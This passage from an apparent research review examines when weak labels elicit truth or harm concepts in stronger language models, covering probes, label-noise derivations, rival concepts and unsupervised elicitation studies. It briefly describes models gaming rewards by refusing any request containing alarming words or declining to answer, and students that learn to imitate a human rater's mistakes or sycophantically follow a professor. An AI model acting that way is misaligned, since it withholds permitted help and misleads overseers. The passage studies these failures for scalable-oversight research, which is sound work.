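Weak labels must therefore both select the intended concept and connect it to the model's behaviour wherever that concept matters. Training a classifier on weak labels can select the intended concept and make connecting it to behaviour look easier than it is.

Suppose the student is a classifier that outputs the probability p = σ(w · h + b) that a statement is true, where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. For a label y of 1 or 0, training changes the weights by an amount proportional to

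(y − p)h.

If the activations h encode truth, training on enough good labels will give w a component along the truth direction. Training therefore creates a connection from truth to the output, whether or not the original model used that direction when writing text. The same is true of training a probe.

A policy, here meaning a model trained to write answers, has to connect the concept to a long series of word choices. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model samples an answer, a supervisor gives it a reward r, and training changes the model's weights in proportion to

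r × ∇ log π(answer | question),

where π is the model's probability of writing that answer and ∇ gives the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase its logarithm. Only answers that the model samples receive rewards. If a correct answer never appears in 1,000 attempts, as in some of Gekhman and colleagues' questions, its probability is probably below 0.3%. Fewer than one in twenty batches of 16 answers would then contain it, so even a perfect supervisor would rarely have a chance to reward it. Finetuning on answers written by the supervisor avoids this problem, but then the supervisor must know the answer, not just recognise it.

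A reward also applies to the whole answer and doesn't indicate why the answer was good. A model can avoid penalties for falsehood by declining to comment, and penalties for harm by refusing any request that contains an alarming word. Neither requires the model to act on its representation of truth or harm. Training on English labels may also strengthen the connection between these representations and the model's behavior in English but leave it weak in Tamil.

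Developers often train a preference model and then use it to supply the rewards for training a policy. In the weak-to-strong experiments on ChatGPT's preference data, the student only predicted which answers people would prefer. Even if the student recovered the entire performance gap, the result would show that weak labels can train a good preference model, but not whether a policy trained on its rewards behaves well.

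There is some evidence that training a model to talk about a concept can change its behaviour. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations without the interruption, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" became prominent in the J-space, and erasing those representations removed most of the improvement. The researchers chose the principles, so the experiment doesn't show that error-prone labels from a weaker model would have the same effect.

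## Does a clear linear representation predict success with weak labels?

If probe accuracy measures salience, as Burns and colleagues suggest it might, weak labels should recover much of the performance gap when probe accuracy is high. But researchers could measure salience in several other ways, and different measures sometimes rank the same two concepts differently.

### Measures that can disagree

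There are at least six candidates:

- probe accuracy on new examples
- margin, the gap between the classes relative to their spread
- variance share, how much of the total variation in the activations lies along the concept's direction
- few-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly after a few labelled examples in its prompt
- label count, the number of labels a learner needs to reach a given accuracy
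- weight change, how far finetuning has to move the model's weights

The last of these follows a suggestion by Burns and colleagues that eliciting a salient concept shouldn't require changing the model much.

Suppose a model encodes whether a statement is true along one coordinate of its activations, and whether its tone is formal or casual along another. True statements average +1 on the truth coordinate and false ones −1, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each class. Formal statements average +10 on the tone coordinate and casual ones −10, with a standard deviation of 10. Half of the statements are true and half are formal, and truth and tone are unrelated.

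| Measure | Truth | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best probe | over 99.9% | 84% |
| Margin | 8 | 2 |
| Variance along the coordinate | 1.06 | 200 |
| Weight needed for an average score of ±3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Labels needed by a difference-in-means probe | tens of thousands | about ten |

Truth is more salient than tone by the first two measures and less salient by the other three. Few-shot accuracy is not included because it depends on how the model's later layers use each coordinate.

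The label counts differ so much because tone interferes with learning truth. With n truth labels, the "true" and "false" groups will differ slightly in tone by chance, and a difference-in-means probe includes that difference in its weights. This typically adds noise of about 400/√n to the probe's scores, while truth contributes 2, so the noise falls to the same size only at 40,000 labels. Logistic regression could learn to ignore tone and would need far fewer labels, so the number needed also depends on the learner.

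Finetuning can favour the concept with more variance over the one that is easier to classify. Suppose every true statement in the training data is formal and every false one is casual, so the labels fit both concepts, and the class averages differ 10 times as much in tone as in truth. A classifier that starts with zero weights first changes them in proportion to these differences, so the weight on tone grows 10 times as fast as the weight on truth. The tone coordinate is also 10 times as large, so tone initially contributes 100 times as much to the classifier's scores. Finetuning would therefore begin by learning tone, even though a truth probe could be nearly perfect on this model's activations.

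### Random errors shrink the direction without turning it

Weak labels are at their most useful when their errors are random. Suppose half of the statements are true, and the supervisor gets each label wrong with probability e. Let μ_T be the average activation for true statements and μ_F the average for false ones. Each labelled group is then a mixture of the two classes, with these averages:

labelled "true": (1 − e)μ_T + eμ_F

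labelled "false": eμ_T + (1 − e)μ_F

Subtracting the second from the first gives

(1 − 2e)(μ_T − μ_F).

This is the correct difference-in-means direction scaled by 1 − 2e, so if 30% of the labels are wrong, it keeps 40% of its length. The midpoint between the two averages doesn't change, so with enough labels the probe classifies new statements exactly as it would if every label had been correct.

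Label errors shrink the signal while the sampling noise stays about the same, so with an error rate of e, the probe needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to locate the direction equally well. That is 6.25 times as many when 30% of the labels are wrong and 100 times as many when 45% are. If the supervisor makes more mistakes on one class than on the other, the direction is still correct, but the halfway point shifts and the probe needs a new threshold.

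All of this assumes that, within each class, errors are independent of the activations. The true statements that the supervisor gets wrong must have the same average activation as the ones it gets right. If they don't, let c_T and c_F be the averages for correctly labelled true and false statements, and m_T and m_F the averages for mislabelled ones. With the same error rate in both classes, the difference becomes

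(1 − e)(c_T − c_F) − e(m_T − m_F).

Suppose the supervisor mislabels true statements mostly when they contain "not", but its mistakes on false statements are spread evenly. The group labelled "false" then contains extra negated statements, so the estimated direction tilts towards negation. Adding more labels only gives a more precise estimate of this tilted direction. Weak models' mistakes do depend on the example, so the favourable case of random errors is unusual.

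### Experiments that changed salience

In 2023, Burns and colleagues compared probes with finetuning on a subset of their language tasks. With correct labels, linear probes reached an average accuracy of 72% and finetuning reached 82%, which means the strong model's final activations didn't represent most of these tasks completely linearly. The team then finetuned the model on weak labels and trained a new probe on correct labels. This probe reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap between the original probes and finetuning on correct labels.

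The new probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student trained on weak labels alone. Finetuning on imperfect labels had therefore made the correct answers easier for a probe to read, and the student's own output did not make full use of this. Burns and colleagues suggest first using weak labels to make the concept more linear, then eliciting it with a simpler, probe-based method. But they trained their probe on correct labels, which a weak supervisor couldn't have supplied.

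The 72% may also understate how linear these concepts are. The probes read only the final activations, just before the output, and truth can be clearer in the middle layers. The figures are averages over ordinary language tasks, so they don't show how probes for truth or harm would compare.

A second experiment tried to make a concept more salient without any labels. An earlier study had found that a language model trained on online reviews develops a clear internal representation of sentiment. Following that idea, Burns and colleagues finetuned their models to predict the text of the conversations and answers in ChatGPT's preference data, ignoring which answers people had preferred. They then trained the student on weak preference labels. The extra step raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though they gave the strong ceiling the same extra training. PGR reached between 30%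 and 40% when they also stopped training at the best moment, which they could identify only by checking against correct labels.

This is some of the best evidence that salience matters, because the researchers intervened instead of comparing tasks that differ in many ways. However, they measured the gain in PGR, not whether human preference became more salient. Some of the answers came from humans or stronger models, so the model may also have learned from the text what good answers look like.

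Burns and colleagues also tested few-shot prompting on seven language tasks. With correct labels in the prompt, accuracy was poor for most model sizes but competitive with finetuning for the largest models. With weak labels, prompting the largest students matched or beat plain finetuning, though finetuning with the extra reward for confidence generally did better than either. They suspect that pretraining text contained versions of many of these tasks, and that this helps prompting more than finetuning.

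### Which errors does a student copy?

Later theories assume that the supervisor's errors come from its own weaker representation rather than occurring at random. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study linear classifiers with many more features than labels. In their model, the features have more variance in a few favoured directions than in the rest. The correct answer depends only on the sign of the coordinate along one of these favoured directions, so a perfect linear classifier always exists.

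The supervisor learns from n correct labels, using features in which the right direction stands out less than in the student's. Under the theorem's conditions, the supervisor's accuracy falls towards 50% as n grows, but a student trained on enough of its labels approaches 100%. The student has all of the supervisor's features, so it could have imitated the supervisor exactly. Wu and Sahai deliberately chose this case over independent label noise, which they consider more trivial. Their proof holds only up to a certain number of weak labels, and they expect the student to imitate its supervisor once labels far outnumber features.

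They simulated two settings with n = 50, one where the theory predicts success and one where it predicts failure, and the results matched both predictions. According to their formulas, the first setting has 2,500 features, and each favoured direction has about 26 times the variance of an ordinary one. The second has 353 features and a variance ratio of only about 1.6. The intended concept is perfectly decodable in both, so the best achievable probe accuracy could not have predicted which student would succeed. Variance is a better guide here, although the settings also differ in their number of features.

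Truth may do well by this standard. Bürger and colleagues' two truth directions accounted for about 10% of the raw variation in Llama 3 8B's activations on short factual statements. Those activations have 4,096 dimensions, so an average pair of directions would account for about 0.05%, which is 200 times less. But half of those statements were false by design, and truth may account for much less of the variation in ordinary conversation.

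Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also tie success to variance, but with a nonlinear student. They model pretraining as starting the student in the direction of greatest variance in its data. They prove that this can help if the starting direction is close enough to the correct one and the supervisor's bias is small enough. In their simulation, the supervisor's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the correct direction. A student that started with a similarity of 0.1 never beat the supervisor, while students that started at 0.7 or above soon did. With further training, the successful students slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's level.

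Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask which of the supervisor's errors the student will learn. They treat finetuning as fitting a linear function to representations that stay fixed. Their main result concerns the average squared difference between the predictions of the student and the strong ceiling. Up to a small error, it equals

‖P_s(I − P_w)y/√n‖²

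where y is the list of n correct labels. P_w keeps the part of those labels that the weak model can express through the main components of its representation, so I − P_w leaves the part it misses. P_s then keeps whatever the strong model can express of that missing part. The student therefore copies the supervisor's errors to the extent that they fit its own main components. The theorem requires these main components to look much the same in the training sample as in the wider data, and the remaining components to be either very small or without any pattern.

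In the example, the correct label y has a variance of 1. The weak model's main feature mixes y with unrelated noise, and 60% of its variance comes from y. The weak model's average squared error is 0.4. The strong model's main feature is y itself. The strong model fits the weak labels almost perfectly, but its error on new examples is only 0.16, because the minor features it used to memorise the noise have almost no effect on those examples. The remaining error arises because its predictions have the right sign but are only 60% as large as they should be, much as random errors shortened the difference-in-means direction.

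Now suppose that the strong model has a second main feature that encodes the same noise. By the same formula, the student copies all of the supervisor's error and scores 0.4. PGR computed from squared error falls from 0.6 to 0, even though a probe could recover the correct answer perfectly in both cases. A clear representation of truth is therefore not enough, because the outcome also depends on how clearly the student represents whatever causes the supervisor's mistakes.

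To apply this without correct labels, Xue and colleagues use the size of P_s(I − P_w) alone, which measures how much the strong model can express that the weak one cannot. They varied the supervisor and kept the student fixed in three sets of experiments:

- 150 small transformers supervised one larger model on predicting the properties of molecules.
- 22 embedding models, which turn text into vectors, supervised another on two sets of moral judgements, called Justice and Commonsense.
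- 28 language models supervised Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension.

They report a strong rank correlation with the student's error in all three, including the last, where they finetuned the whole student. Among smaller supervisors, the measure predicted the student's error much better than the size of their representations did. However, it depends on two settings that the researchers had to choose. More capable supervisors also tend to score better on it, so it may partly be detecting which supervisors give better labels. Its value is the same for a given set of texts whether the labels are about truth, harm or tone. It can help researchers choose a supervisor for a given student, but it can't help them decide which of two concepts is more salient.

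### Choosing a concept from examples

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, are more pessimistic about finetuning on weak labels. They represent a strong model as a mixture of concepts, each with its own way of answering and a weight for how often the model uses it by default. The weak supervisor uses the right concept but gives poor answers. In one example, the concept is talking like a pirate, and the supervisor, Falcon 7B, adopts the voice but names John Wayne as the star of a film when it was Paul Newman.

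They prove that plain finetuning on such labels leaves an error of at least

[1/(1 + η)]² × B_weak + [η/(1 + η)]² × B_strong

plus another term that is never negative. B_weak and B_strong are the squared biases of the supervisor and of the original strong model, and η is how strongly training holds the student near its starting point. If both biases are 1, this floor never drops below 0.5, whatever the value of η. If the supervisor's errors are random instead, finetuning can be unbiased but needs more data, as in the derivation above.

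Their alternative is to put some of the weak labels in the strong model's prompt, have it answer the other questions again, and finetune on the new answers. Given a few pirate-style examples, GPT-3.5 answered the film question in the same voice but named Paul Newman. It took the concept from the examples but used its own facts. When they instead finetuned GPT-3.5 directly on Falcon's answers, it adopted the voice but failed to list words that rhyme with "instruct", which the original model could do.

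In this framework, a concept's default weight acts as its salience. A larger weight lowers the error from plain finetuning and gives the concept an advantage when the model infers it from examples. But the theory makes strong assumptions. The intended concept must already be in the strong model's mixture, and one version of the analysis treats the examples in the prompt as independent, which Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge is demanding. They also assume that the supervisor's distorted version of the concept does not overlap with any of the strong model's other concepts. A supervisor that confuses harm with alarming words would violate this assumption.

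The theories of Wu and Sahai and of Xue and colleagues keep the student's features fixed, but *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a two-layer student that learns new ones. Its linear supervisor can only guess on the hardest examples. Most of the theories discussed here also assume that the supervisor labels the same kind of data it learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that the student can do worse than its supervisor when this assumption fails. The student did worse for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

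### Training on a probe's answers

If probes pick out salient concepts, they might help clean up weak labels. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried this with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. With plain finetuning on weak labels, the student beat the supervisor on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement.

The team then trained two kinds of probe to predict the weak labels from activations in the student's middle layer. One was logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The other gave each example the average label of its 50 nearest neighbours. Both settings discourage a probe from fitting individual errors, and should push it towards whatever stands out most in the activations. The team used the probes in three ways:

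- as classifiers, in place of the finetuned student
- as filters, to remove the 10% of training examples on which the probe and the weak label disagreed most
- as labellers, to replace all the weak labels with the probe's predictions before finetuning the student

All three generally did worse than plain finetuning, though they sometimes beat it on individual datasets. The team tried other layers and settings but found none that were clearly better.

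EleutherAI suggests that plain finetuning may already elicit nearly all the relevant information in the student model. The experiments also fit a less optimistic explanation, which is that replacing the weak labels with a probe's predictions could add errors as well as remove them. Burns and colleagues found that probes on frozen activations performed well below finetuning even with correct labels. A probe trained on weak labels will also learn some of the supervisor's errors if those errors are systematic. Results could still be better for truth or harm, where probes trained on correct labels are often very accurate.

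The team also had the finetuned student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and did this twice. This didn't consistently help. They point out that a student trained this way many times would probably converge on whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the original task.

### Does probe accuracy predict the student's accuracy?

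Yao and colleagues come closest to testing this on a safety trait. They used checkpoints saved throughout the pretraining of two models, 154 from Pythia 6.9B and 317 from OLMo 7B. They trained each checkpoint to predict which of two answers was preferred, using weak labels from a 1-billion-parameter model of the same family. They did this with one dataset about harmlessness and another about helpfulness. They also trained linear probes on each checkpoint's last layer with correct labels.

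The students failed to beat their supervisors at the earliest checkpoints, but they improved quickly and then levelled off. Probe accuracy followed a similar path. The table shows how well two measures predict the students' accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for. Evaluation loss is a standard measure of how well pretraining is going.

| Student | Task | R² for probe accuracy | R² for evaluation loss |
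|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | Harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo 7B | Harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo 7B | Helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Probe accuracy was the better predictor in three of the four cases, and clearly so for harmlessness. This is evidence that a model needs some linear representation of a preference for weak labels about it to work.

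This result is much weaker evidence that a clearer representation leads to a higher PGR. The correlations with probe accuracy cover only the first 50 checkpoints of each model, when almost everything about the model is improving. Also, the outcome measured is the student's accuracy, which can rise while PGR stays the same. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%. If an early checkpoint has a ceiling of 64% and its student scores 62%, the PGR is 0.5. If a later checkpoint has a ceiling of 72% and its student scores 66%, the PGR is still 0.5.

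The students may have been close to linear probes, since the main text describes them as a linear output layer on top of a frozen model. If so, the study mostly compares a probe trained on correct labels with one trained on weak labels, using the same activations, and we would expect the two to improve together. Finetuning the whole student could give a different result.

None of these studies compares the quality of a truth probe with PGR, and the study of harmlessness preferences doesn't use PGR as its outcome. A direct comparison would need many pairs of models and concepts, with supervisors of similar accuracy. Xue and colleagues' theory suggests also training a second probe to predict where the supervisor is wrong. Among students with equally good truth probes, PGR should be lower when the second probe works well.

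## When do weak labels pick out a different concept from the intended one?

Weak labels can pick out an unintended concept that fits them less well than the intended one, if the unintended concept is salient enough. This trade-off between fit and salience appears even in a model with only two features.

### A model with two features

Suppose a student encodes the intended concept as a feature that is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and an unrelated rival concept as a feature that is +2 for "yes" and −2 for "no". A probe could read both perfectly, but the rival feature is twice as strong. The weak labels, also +1 or −1, agree with the intended concept 75% of the time and with the rival 60% of the time.

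The student fits these labels by ridge regression. It chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, which is L times the sum of the squared weights. If a feature has strength s and the labels agree with it a fraction q of the time, its contribution to the student's prediction has size

(2q − 1) × s² / (s² + L).

The factor 2q − 1 measures how well the concept fits the labels, from 0 at chance to 1 for a perfect match. The other factor is the share of the contribution that remains after the penalty. It is larger for a strong feature because a strong feature needs only a small weight to have the same effect. The intended feature therefore contributes 0.5 × 1/(1 + L) and the rival 0.2 × 4/(4 + L).

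| Penalty L | Intended feature | Rival feature | Student's accuracy on the intended concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | tie |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.057 | 50% |

When the two concepts give different answers, the student follows the one that contributes more. If L is below 4, the student always gives the intended answer and is 25 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor. If L is above 4, it always gives the rival concept's answer and is right only half the time, so the PGR falls from 1 to −1. The calculation assumes unlimited labels, so collecting more would not help.

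Early stopping has a similar effect. If the student starts from zero weights and trains by gradient descent with no penalty, the contribution after training time t (in suitable units) is

(2q − 1) × (1 − e^(−s²t)).

The rival feature's contribution initially grows 1.6 times as fast as the intended feature's and stays larger until t is about 0.37, so a student that stops training before then has learned the wrong concept. At that time, the rival feature has reached 77% of its final size and the intended feature 31%.

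Now suppose the two concepts are swapped, so that the intended one is the stronger feature but matches only 60% of the labels. A student trained without a penalty then learns the rival concept, while one trained with a penalty above 4, or stopped early enough, learns the intended one. Regularisation and early stopping favour the stronger feature, so they help only if that feature is the intended concept.

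### Does regularisation help in practice?

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists heavier regularisation and early stopping among the existing explanations for why students outperform their supervisors. Whether regularisation helps depends on which solutions it favours. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse ridge regression with a different penalty for each direction and show that a student can outperform its supervisor if the student's penalties are better aligned with the target.

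Burns and colleagues tried several kinds of regularisation on their language models, including stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights much as L does. None gave a significant improvement. Stopping training early, at the best point as judged by correct labels, raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on ChatGPT's preference data. In those experiments, the students seem to have learned the intended concept before they learned the supervisor's errors.

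Neural networks may favour strong features even without an explicit penalty. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained classifiers on synthetic data with two features, one of which predicted the labels better while the other was stronger. Linear classifiers relied on the stronger feature only slightly more than an optimal classifier would. Adding a single nonlinear layer made this bias larger. The bias also grew with depth in one setting, where the stronger feature matched 85% of the labels, and the weaker one matched 90%, but the stronger feature was 64 times as strong. These networks learned from scratch, so the size of the bias may differ in a pretrained language model.

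### Banana, shed and Alice

Research on finding truth without labels had already run into rival concepts. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which appends "Yes" and "No" to each question and looks for a direction that gives the two versions confident probabilities that add up to 1. Collin Burns and colleagues hoped that truth would be one of the few features with this property.

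In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the method's objective equally well. They also randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. Unsupervised methods then often sorted the prompts by the added word, and did no better than chance at judging whether a review was positive. Adding the opinion of a character called Alice had a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than Alice's opinion.

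### More realistic rivals

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on more natural rival concepts in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Some methods prompted the model, either with no examples or with examples it had labelled itself in earlier rounds. Others trained linear probes, including contrast-consistent search and a probe fitted to Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" number comparisons. None of these methods used correct labels for the task itself, though the researchers used such labels to set upper limits for comparison.

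One task used school maths problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and asked Llama 3.1 8B which was more correct. The researchers then gave one of the two solutions, chosen at random, an irrelevant distinguishing feature:

- For sycophancy, the prompt said that a professor had given the same answer as that solution.
- For punctuation, the solution gained extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
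- For tense, the solution was in the past or future tense instead of the present.

The professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the punctuation was altered, and within 2 points when the tense was altered. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a professor is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. They had no separate measure of salience, so the experiment can't test whether salience predicts the size of the drop. A professor's answer is also evidence of the correct answer in most text, and nothing in the prompts indicated that this professor was right only half the time.

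Their second dataset, LIAR, contains political claims from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. All the methods correctly followed political leaning when the prompt was about whether a claim was left-wing. But with a prompt about factual correctness, all of them except ensembles of one kind of probe still matched political leaning better than correctness. Salience may not be the only reason, because an 8B model probably doesn't encode whether many of these claims are true, while their wording often reveals their political leaning.

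The third dataset, Civil Comments, contains comments from a news site, and the two competing concepts were toxicity and sexual explicitness. Even when the prompt specified sexual explicitness, the answers from every method except one kind of prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better. Toxicity, a safety concept, was the more salient of the two, so safety concepts are not always the less salient ones. But a developer who wanted to filter sexual content would still have filtered toxic comments instead.

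These rivals were unrelated to the correct answers, so accurate labels could have ruled them out. In the two-feature model, a rival that matches only half of the labels contributes nothing, however strong it is. Weak labels rule out rivals less reliably. If the supervisor also tends to agree with the professor, more than half of its labels will match the professor's answers, and the labels could then pick out a salient rival instead of the intended concept.

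### From number comparisons to malicious commands

Canavan and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 models whether sequences of ten computer commands looked suspicious. Some sequences downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. In practice, most available examples would be harmless, so the researchers also trained on unlabelled sets that were 99% or 100% safe. With these sets, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 in the 70B model. The shortage of malicious examples could not affect this probe because it was not trained on the command data.

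The probe compared the activations for "Yes" and "No" after the question about suspicious commands and scored which answer looked more true, although it had learned nothing about malware. A truth direction can therefore help to read out a judgement of harm, as long as someone asks the model the right question. This gives some support to the idea that a supervisor only needs to pick out a concept the model already has.

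In the 8B model, however, the same probe reached only 0.67, while contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 with a balanced training set. Two models are too few to establish a trend with model size. The unsupervised methods also did poorly on balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's shorter account, attributes this partly to salient features such as answer length.

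Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes, and mixing unsupervised training with correct labels from easier tasks. Both helped sometimes but not reliably. The failures would also be hard to notice in practice, because people would use these methods when they had no correct labels to check against.

The study covered prompting and probes but did not test supervised finetuning or weak-to-strong methods. It shows that political leaning and toxicity can displace the concept specified in a prompt, but it does not show whether a student finetuned on weak labels would make the same mistake.

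### Rivals in weak-to-strong training

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, directly studied training on weak labels, mostly with images. In their example, a supervisor learns to tell cows from camels using photos that mostly show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so the background is the rival concept. The supervisor's representation mixes the animal with its background, and the student trained on its labels has a representation that separates them better.

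Whether the student beats the supervisor depends on the share of unusual photos, such as cows in deserts, in the dataset that trained the supervisor and in the one the supervisor labels for the student. Liu and colleagues prove, for a linear model of finetuning, that the student always beats the supervisor if the two shares are equal and there are enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to beat it even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the gap grows. Experiments on image benchmarks supported the theory.

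This is a safety concern because developers want supervision to work on requests unlike those the supervisor learned from. For example, a supervisor that rarely saw harmless requests with violent words in training may mislabel many of them when they become common.

To address this, Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident. This consistently improved results across ten supervisor-student pairs, and did not require anyone to identify the unusual photos.

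### The supervisor's answer as the rival

One rival always fits the weak labels perfectly: the supervisor's own answers, which the human simulator in the diamond-vault example learns to give.

To adapt the two-feature model to this case, suppose the supervisor is right 75% of the time and the student has two uncorrelated features, one for the truth and one for the part of the labels that the truth doesn't explain. Without a penalty, the truth feature pushes the prediction on a mislabelled example towards the right answer by 0.5, but the other feature pushes it towards the wrong answer by 1.5, so the student repeats every mistake. The student corrects these mistakes only if the share of the truth feature that survives the penalty, s²/(s² + L), is more than three times the share for the other feature. If the truth feature has strength 2 and the other has strength 1, L must be above 8. If they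 are equally strong, no penalty is enough.

In an experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues trained a supervisor probe on only some of the numbers in each of a language model's activations. They then used the supervisor's labels to train a student probe on all of the numbers. The student could imitate the supervisor exactly, and it was barely more accurate. When they replaced the supervisor's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to one supervisor's labels, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, which means it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

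Finetuned students also copied their supervisors' errors. In all three settings, the students' agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect student would agree with it 70% of the time. A student that agrees 80% of the time must share the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions, or a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

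Larger students copied fewer of the weak model's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit, at least with limited data. When they instead flipped the correct labels on the longest prompts, which is an easy pattern to learn, students picked up the errors much faster than they picked up a real weak model's errors.

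In the most extreme test, each prompt ended with the supervisor's answer, written as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect". Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The student represented the tasks as well as before, but it could now fit the labels much more easily by copying the answer from the prompt.

### Why the confidence loss helps

Burns and colleagues' extra training term for confidence is meant to prevent this kind of imitation. In ordinary finetuning, the target for each example is the weak supervisor's probability, p_weak. The confidence loss replaces it with

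(1 − α) × p_weak + α × own answer,

where the student's own answer counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose that, after this point, the supervisor gives a statement a 20% chance of being true but the student leans towards true. The target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training now strengthens the student's answer instead of correcting it.

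The weak labels therefore have the most influence early in training, when they only need to indicate a concept. Later, the student mostly learns from its own answers, which limits how far it can drift towards the supervisor's mistakes. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a few cases, the student's answers matched the ground truth more often than they matched the weak labels. For smaller students, the method performed slightly worse than plain finetuning.

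The confidence loss formula doesn't refer to truth, so if the student starts out with a rival concept, the loss will strengthen that concept instead. Canavan and colleagues saw something similar with the prompting method that reuses the model's own labels. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, it ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. The confidence loss also did little when the prompt contained the supervisor's answer, reaching an average PGR of only 0.046.

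Detecting harm is also difficult because harmful requests are usually rare. Burns and colleagues set the threshold for a "yes" so that half of the student's answers in each batch pass it. This suits their balanced datasets, but for rare harms they would have to estimate the right share of "yes" answers from the weak labels. In preliminary work, related confidence losses performed poorly on highly unbalanced data.

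### Predicting human raters

Burns and colleagues warn that imitation of the supervisor's errors may be a bigger problem in future than in their experiments. Their student models had learned to predict internet text, most of it written by people, so they were unlikely to have developed a feature for the mistakes of a small language model. A future model supervised by humans will have been trained extensively to predict what humans think and say. It could therefore have a strong feature for "what a human rater would say" that fits the labels perfectly.

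Farquhar and colleagues give a similar reason to expect such features. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs is mostly consistent, so checking the model's answers for consistency would not distinguish these beliefs from the model's own. Probes trained on uncontroversial facts don't distinguish them either, because the true statements about those facts are also the ones people commonly make.

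The finding that larger student models copy fewer errors may not carry over to human supervisors, because a larger model might be worse at imitating a small language model but better at imitating a person. Burns and colleagues propose checking their results by having people with limited knowledge, such as third-grade pupils, supervise the strongest models. The most useful test would compare student models trained on the pupils' labels with student models trained on equally accurate labels from a small language model. If the student models copied more of the pupils' mistakes, and the difference grew with model size, then experiments with weak models would overstate how well human supervision will work.

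## Do safety traits really recover less of the performance gap than task accuracy?

Competing concepts might explain why safety traits gain less from weak labels than task accuracy does, but the size of that difference is uncertain. Only a few studies report PGR (the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes) for anything like a safety trait, and they use different models, data and scores, all of which affect PGR.

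In the best-known comparison, Burns and colleagues found that PGR on language tasks was often above 0.5 for the largest students and stayed above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors. On ChatGPT's preference data, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never exceeded 0.2, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

The chess results show that weak supervision can recover just as little of the performance gap on a capability as it does on preferences. With the smallest supervisors, PGR on chess puzzles was close to zero, although it could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. For a given supervisor, PGR on chess also fell as the student grew, but PGR on language tasks rose. A low PGR on preferences therefore doesn't need an explanation specific to safety.

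Predicting preferences also differs from recognising harm, because people may prefer an answer for being more useful, more accurate or less harmful. MultiPref, a public preference dataset used in *ResponseRank* (2025), records separate judgements of which answer is more helpful, more truthful and more harmless. A single overall preference combines these, so a student can predict it badly and still recognise harm well.

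Four of the 22 language datasets that Burns and colleagues used would make a fairer comparison. They come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements, and cover justice, duty, virtue and utilitarian reasoning. The models, training and scoring were the same as for the other language tasks. However, the researchers hid the dataset names in their plots for confidentiality, so outsiders can't tell which results come from ETHICS.

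EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, but three of the four ETHICS datasets were uninformative because the supervisor, student and ceiling all had AUROCs above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. The fourth was among the 21 datasets with a positive PGR.

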